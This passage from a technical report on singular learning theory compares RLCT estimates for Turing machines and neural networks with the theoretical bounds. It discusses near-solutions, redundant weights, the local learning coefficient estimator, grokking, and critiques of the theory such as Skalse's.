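Every estimate is far below the regular value, which is 15 for detectA and 120 for parityCheck. Clift and colleagues say their detectA estimates are rough but consistent with the theory, and take little computation. They say accurate estimates would need much longer Markov chains.

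The straight lines fit well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.98. That is weak evidence that the slope equals the RLCT, because a curve such as RT/(R + T) also looks almost straight over a narrow range of temperatures, even when its slope is well below λ.

### Comparison with the bounds

Waring considers the detectA estimates consistent with his upper bound of 6. Two of the eight exceed 6, and one slightly exceeds Clift and colleagues' bound of 8, but every estimate is either below 5, the bound from the 20-dimensional families, or within one standard deviation of it. These bounds assume output noise. Without it, the RLCT of detectA lies between 2 and 10, and all eight estimates fall in that range. The estimates would have to be much more precise to test the bounds.

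The parityCheck estimates conflict with the theory. The last read of the run gives a lower bound on the RLCT of 5 with output noise and 10 without it, but all three estimates are below 5. The RLCT of parityCheck must also be at least as large as that of detectA, because the lower bound for parityCheck equals the upper bound for detectA, with or without noise. But for strings of up to seven letters, the estimates are 3.9 for parityCheck and 6.5 and 8.1 for detectA.

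The estimates also trend in the wrong direction as string length increases. Allowing longer strings adds inputs to the problem, and Waring proved that this never lowers the RLCT, but the estimates for both problems fall from the shortest maximum length to the longest. With so few data sets, part of the fall could be due to chance. If the standard deviations describe the spread across data sets, the drop from 8.1 to 3.2 is about 2.6 standard errors.

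### Too few effective examples

Part of the explanation may be that tempering leaves very little effective data. At a temperature of log 500, 200 examples count as about 32. For parityCheck, 100 examples at a temperature of log 300 count as fewer than 18, and the model has 240 parameters.

The last read in parityCheck shows how much this matters. An entry that must lead to one of six states has five wrong states to rule out, which together contribute 5 to the noise-free RLCT. If R examples test the entry once each and everything else is correct, the slope is

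(R/(R + T))² + (R/(R + 2T))² + … + (R/(R + 5T))².

In the data with strings of up to five letters, about 17.5 of the 100 strings should be accepted and 82.5 rejected. If all the accepted strings end on one entry and all the rejected strings on another, the two entries contribute 1.5 and 3.5 to the slope, about 5 in total instead of 10. Chains close to an exact solution could therefore give an estimate far below the true RLCT. But the published estimates are even lower, although a working parityCheck machine needs many other components. This suggests that the chains may have spent much of their time away from exact solutions.

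### Near-solutions

The free energy formula implies that imperfect codes can outweigh the exact solutions when n is small. Clift and colleagues call regions of such codes "siren minima".

The detectA data readily allow them because almost every string contains an A. A string of length ℓ has none with probability 2^(−ℓ). A data set of 200 examples contains an average of 5.9 strings without an A when lengths range from 4 to 7, and 3.5 when they range from 4 to 10. A machine that always accepts is therefore right on about 97% or 98% of the examples. If all five entries other than (reject, blank) lead to accept, the machine accepts every string, whatever it writes and wherever it moves. This condition fixes only five parameters, while the largest known families of exact solutions fix ten.

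Without output noise, a machine that is certain to accept has an infinite loss if the data contain even one string of B's. The loss is finite if every entry instead leads to reject with a small probability p and otherwise to accept, because the machine then rejects any string with probability p. The loss is lowest when p equals the proportion of strings of B's in the data. The total is then about 26.5 nats for lengths 4 to 7, and 17.8 nats for lengths 4 to 10.

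Whether this region outweighs the exact solutions depends on the temperature. Suppose its total loss is E nats higher and its RLCT is lower by δ. Keeping only the leading terms of the free energy, it has more of the tempered posterior when

E/T < δ log(n/T).

| Longest string | Strings without an A | Extra loss E | δ needed at T = 1 | δ needed at T = log 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.9 | 26.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
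| 10 | 3.5 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

To dominate the ordinary posterior, the near-solution needs a much lower RLCT than the exact solutions. At the temperature used in the experiments, a difference of about 1 is enough, and this becomes easier to achieve as the strings get longer. If δ were 5 and strings had up to ten letters, exact solutions would outweigh the near-solution after about 325 examples in the ordinary posterior, and after about 2,500 in a tempered posterior with T = log n.

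The sampler may therefore have measured the geometry around near-solutions, which could explain why the estimates fall as the strings get longer. This is an inference from the design. The published tables do not show how many of the sampled codes rejected strings of B's.

Near-solutions can also raise an estimate. Imai shows that as the temperatures get closer together, the slope approaches the variance of the total loss divided by T². A chain that moves between two regions with different average losses has extra variance. If it spends half its time in each and the averages differ by 20 nats, the extra variance adds about 2.6 to the estimate at T = log 500. The high and widely spread values for strings of up to seven letters could come from chains that visited both regions. The lower values for longer strings could come from chains that stayed mostly among near-solutions.

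Even a chain that stays near the exact solutions gives a lower slope when the strings are longer. In detectA's original table, the next state for (reject, blank) matters only on strings without an A, which the machine finishes by reading blanks until time runs out. The data contain an average of 31 such reads for lengths 4 to 7 and 18 for lengths 4 to 10. By the formula for one needed parameter, this entry's contribution to the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.55, while the true contribution is 1. This drop is too small to explain the whole trend.

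The argument about near-solutions depends on the shortest string being four letters long, as in Clift and colleagues' table of settings. Waring describes the same experiments with strings as short as one letter. With strings that short, the data sets would contain between 20 and 28 strings without an A on average, and a machine that accepts every string would fit the data much less well.

An experimenter could test the explanation by drawing half the examples from the strings without an A. This would not change the RLCT, which depends only on which strings can occur. With 200 examples, a machine that ignores its input would then have a total loss of at least 139 nats. At T = log 500, that machine could outweigh the exact solutions only if its RLCT were about 6.4 lower than theirs.

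## Do neural networks show the same gap?

A neural network's parameters are its weights, and many of them can also vary without changing the output. In the simplest kind of network, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results and applies a fixed curved function such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The network's output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

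### Redundant weights

If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output, like the contents of a table entry that the machine never reads. If a tanh unit's incoming weights are all zero, it always outputs zero, so its outgoing weight is free. Two units with the same incoming weights act as one, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Swapping two units along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged, but like renaming states, it produces copies of a solution and no free parameters.

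Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's sum is negative for every input that can occur, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the network's output, and its incoming weights can vary as long as the sum stays negative. As with an unread entry, this redundancy depends on which inputs are possible. ReLUs that are in use have another redundancy, which has no counterpart in the table. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output the same.

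For a case small enough to work out, take the network a·tanh(bx) and suppose the true function is zero, with normally distributed noise of variance 1 in the data. The loss is

K(a, b) = ½ × average of a² tanh²(bx) ≈ ½ a²b² × average of x²

when b is small. Near the origin K therefore behaves like a²b², which by the product rule has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2. The two weights count as one parameter. If the true function is tanh(x) instead, the only solutions are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The loss curves in both directions there, so λ = 1 and the weights count as two. The effective size of this network depends on whether the task needs its hidden unit.

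### Effects that cancel

One source of error can offset another in a neural network because weights may be negative, whereas Waring's lemma rules this out in a transition table. For example, two units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 together contribute nothing to the output. Both still respond to the inputs, and deleting either one would change the output, so testing the units one at a time would miss this redundancy.

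Cancellation can also make a needed weight count for less than one parameter. The following calculation is not in the papers. Let the network be a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x) and the true function be tanh(x). In one solution, the first unit computes the whole function, with a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 2. Here a₁, b₁ and a₂ must keep their values and b₂ is free, so λ = 3/2.

Another solution splits the output equally between the units, with a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. If b₁ rises by r and b₂ falls by r, the changes proportional to r cancel, and the output changes in proportion to r². The loss then grows like r⁴, so the difference between the incoming weights counts as half a parameter. Their average counts as one, the sum of the outgoing weights counts as one, and the way that sum divides between the units counts as zero. The total is 2.5, which gives λ = 5/4, and the posterior odds in favour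 of splitting the output grow like n^(1/4). The fourth power comes from two separate weights here, whereas in the Turing machine it required repeated reads of the same component.

### Exact values for linear networks

Few networks have a known RLCT. The main exceptions are linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another and apply no nonlinear function. With two matrices, the model is reduced-rank regression, y = BAx plus noise. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe with finding its RLCT in 2005 for every combination of layer sizes and every rank of the true matrix (the number of independent directions in its output).

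Suppose the network has ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, hence 200 weights, and the true function is zero. Setting B to zero fixes 100 weights and leaves A free, which gives the bound λ ≤ 50. A larger family of solutions, in which A sends every input into a five-dimensional subspace of the hidden layer and B sends that subspace to zero, gives a tighter bound. Choosing the subspace takes 5 × 5 = 25 numbers, choosing A given the subspace takes 50, and choosing what B does to the remaining five dimensions takes another 50. The family therefore has dimension 125 and codimension 75, so λ ≤ 37.5.

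The exact value is also 37.5, so the 200 weights count as 75 parameters. This is fewer than the 100 entries of the product BA, even though the network can produce any ten-by-ten matrix.

Aoyagi later extended the formula to any number of layers. The values in the table were calculated for this report by applying the published formula to networks with ten units in every layer and a true function of zero.

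| Weight matrices | Weights | λ | Effective count 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 67 |
| 4 | 400 | 31.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 55 |

Beyond ten matrices, λ stays at 27.5. Every network in the table can represent the same functions, but the deeper ones have more ways to make the product zero. If the true matrix has full rank, though, the effective count is 100 at every depth.

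*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the results for linear units to ReLU networks by dividing the input space into regions. For other networks, researchers mostly have numerical estimates or bounds, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

### Estimating the local RLCT of a trained network

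The usual estimator of the local RLCT comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), whose title is their name for this quantity. Like the method for Turing machines, the estimator measures how much the average loss rises at a raised temperature. But it explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, the trained weights w\*, and uses a single temperature, T = log n.

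The sampler starts at w\* and repeats a simple update many thousands of times. It computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and moves a little way downhill. It also moves slightly back towards w\*, by an amount that a constant γ controls, and adds random noise to every weight. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*),

where both losses are averages per example. If the noise barely raises the loss, many nearby weights work almost as well as w\*, and the estimate is low.

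The pull towards w\* affects what the estimator counts. Suppose the loss in some direction is ½hu², where u is the distance from w\* and h is the curvature. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that this direction contributes

½ × h / (h + γ log n / n)

to the estimate. A steep direction contributes the usual 1/2 and a flat one contributes nothing, but a nearly flat direction contributes a fraction, although its true contribution is 1/2 for any positive h. With γ = 1 and a million examples, a direction with curvature 0.000014 counts for half of what it should.

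Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on randomly generated linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. The estimates tracked the exact values for networks of up to 100 million weights, including when w\* came from gradient training. They tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and the data came from a network that the model could match perfectly.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with roughly 11 million weights, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. No exact value is available for this network, so they compare estimates only with one another, when the networks differ in a single training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next) all went with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen to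 about zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes the estimate as a way to distinguish networks with similar training losses.

There are several reasons not to treat the estimate for a large network as a count of parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler has converged. Steps that are too small make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large can make it too high or make the calculation fail. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w\*. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pull towards w\* gives the same coefficient as a sharply bounded neighbourhood.

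### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs. The exact value is r(200 − r)/2 when the true matrix has rank r. The table's last column uses the curve Lakkapragada fitted to the estimates, −0.429r² + 87.342r, without a constant term.

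| Hidden units r | Weights | Exact λ | Fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 950 | 831 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 3,295 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4,444 |

The fitted values are 11 to 13 percent too low, but they capture most of the gap between λ and half the number of weights, which is 10,000 in the last row.

A second experiment shows that the estimator can indicate a gap where none exists. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 examples. A polynomial of degree k is a regular model with k + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (k + 1)/2, but the estimates were lower. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so Lakkapragada is wrong to suggest that the estimates are low because restricting the inputs to an interval makes different polynomials represent the same function.

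Nearly flat directions are a more likely cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of x²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so changing its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss. At degree 1,000 there are also twice as many coefficients as examples. The estimator measures how many parameters can be detected from the available data, which may be far fewer than the number that would matter with unlimited data.

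*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) followed the estimate during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes accurate on those too. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The network trained on 40 percent of the possible pairs. It had 1,024 hidden units, each squaring its weighted sum. Each unit had 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights, for a total of 162,816 in the network.

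Averaged over 100 training runs, the estimate of λ, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. A measure of average curvature also peaked before the improvement, but it began to rise again after accuracy had levelled off, while the estimate of λ kept falling. This is consistent with the network moving from a memorising solution to one with fewer effective parameters.

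Cullen and colleagues trust the estimates for comparisons but not as absolute values, partly because of their sampler settings. They used γ = 5 and a temperature of n/30, about five times the recommended log n. A direction with curvature 0.17 counts for only half its proper value when their temperature replaces log n in the formula above.

Their exact formulas support this account less than the measured curves do. For a typical solution in which every hidden unit plays a part, the formula gives λ = 80,896, or 161,792 effective parameters, which is almost the full nominal count. This is too high for the task, because the network has 53 outputs for each of 2,809 possible inputs, so its predictions consist of 148,877 numbers and cannot change in more independent directions than that. For the memorising solution the formula gives a λ of at most 27,136, but it holds the incoming weights fixed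 and so describes a smaller model. Taken at face value, the formulas make memorising the simpler solution unless fewer than 344 hidden units play a part after training. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility and call their value for the trained network a generic reference.

They also found that the final estimate grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, and they infer that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant units added. The growth alone does not establish this, because even if a unit contributes nothing, its 53 outgoing weights may have to stay at zero. That can add up to 53/2 to λ, much as unused states raise the RLCT of a Turing machine.

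### Gradient descent and the posterior

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse (2023) criticizes the theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* but does not consider this difference a serious problem, because gradient training behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet replied that the difference is probably larger than Skalse thinks.

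Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show that gradient descent with random batches and a constant step size often approximates sampling from a tempered posterior. Cullen and colleagues cite this result and add that the full connection between the two processes is still an open question. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) also lists an open question for mathematicians about which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

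Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same addition task, and only 168 of them grokked. Even if the posterior favours the general solution, most of these runs did not reach it in the time available. Lakkapragada also tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. The trend went in the expected direction but explained little of the variation.

### Finite data and nearly flat directions

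λ describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit while the network stays the same size. In Vaintrob's essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the main concern is that real networks are only nearly singular. A direction that looks free may have a tiny curvature. For example, if K = a² + 10⁻⁶b², the exact RLCT is 1, but with far fewer than a million examples the data hardly constrain b, and the model behaves as if λ were 1/2. Vaintrob argues that in a large network the exact theory may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

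We can treat the small effects as zero and apply the theory to what remains if there is a clear gap between large effects and small ones. Vaintrob points out that most singular values of trained weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, follow a power law such as i^(−0.4). In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the 500th would be about 0.083 and the last about 0.063, with no clear gap separating large values from small ones. Vaintrob also cites an analysis of modular addition in which the free energy depends on the distribution of weights across all the hidden units, not on the neighbourhood of any singular solution.

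Skalse also objects that the theory relies on the limit of unlimited data. Murfet replied that experiments have to decide whether the asymptotic formula is useful, and that it had worked surprisingly well in small models with modest amounts of data, but left open whether it would help with larger models. Vaintrob could accept this reply. He values the measurements, including those from an earlier study with Nina Panickssery in which the estimate distinguished memorising networks from general ones, but he objects to explaining them by exact singularities. The polynomial experiment supports separating the measurements from that explanation, because its estimates fell well below λ in a model with no singularities.

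### Does a low RLCT explain generalisation?

A network with 500,000 weights can learn to classify handwritten digits from 50,000 examples and do well on new ones, even though it could also represent many functions that fit the same examples but generalise badly. Skalse argues that singular learning theory does not explain why training finds a good function. The theory predicts a preference for functions with a low RLCT, but whether these are simple in the ordinary sense depends on how the model uses its parameters.

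Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse claims that f(x) = x⁴ has a lower RLCT than the simpler function f(x) = 1, because more of the products are zero and so more parameters can vary. But the rules for sums and products give both functions an RLCT of 5/2, since the loss for each is a sum of five squared terms, one per coefficient, and each term contributes 1/2. The multiplicities differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, which makes the penalty for x⁴ lower by 4 log log n, or about 7.7 nats at n = 1,000. The model therefore still favours the more complicated function, but less strongly than a difference in RLCT would imply.

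Lau and colleagues, responding to Skalse, give an example in which the RLCTs do differ. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the loss grows like (1 − w)², so the identity has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it grows like w¹⁶, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The function with the much longer description has the lower RLCT.

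Defenders of the theory accept the mathematical point. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but he agrees with Skalse that it does not explain why neural networks generalise on the data people care about. In another reply, Patrick Forré notes that the theory does give a precise result for Bayesian prediction error, which is approximately λ/n. Explaining the success of networks would still require showing that their solutions for natural data have a low λ.

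There is some reason to expect the same gap in neural networks. Another commenter under the post observes that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and so can represent the same function in more ways. The single tanh unit similarly counted as one parameter for the zero function and two for tanh(x). Skalse agrees that a low RLCT probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption about how they map weights to functions. Skalse argues that, given this assumption, a bias towards simple functions explains generalisation without the RLCT.

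### VC dimension

Long before singular learning theory, statisticians had a measure of model complexity that ignores redundant parameters. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. A model's VC dimension depends only on which classifiers it can represent, so duplicate parameters do not raise it. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner that minimises its training error will come close to the best classifier in the set, given enough examples. Skalse concludes that good generalisation with unlimited data was never a mystery.

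With realistic amounts of data, this guarantee is too weak to explain how well networks generalise. Skalse notes that a network can often fit images with random labels. A network that can fit every labelling of its training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of those images, so the standard bound gives no useful guarantee for a training set of that size. The same bound applies whether the labels are real or random, although the network generalises only when they are real.

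The local RLCT can differ between such cases because it describes one solution on one distribution of data. It can also distinguish models that represent the same functions. When the true function is zero, the linear networks with one and ten weight matrices have effective counts of 100 and 55, but any measure based only on the set of functions must give them the same value. However, the local RLCT gives a narrower guarantee than a VC bound, which holds for every distribution of data and can be calculated before training, because λ depends on a true function that the learner does not know.
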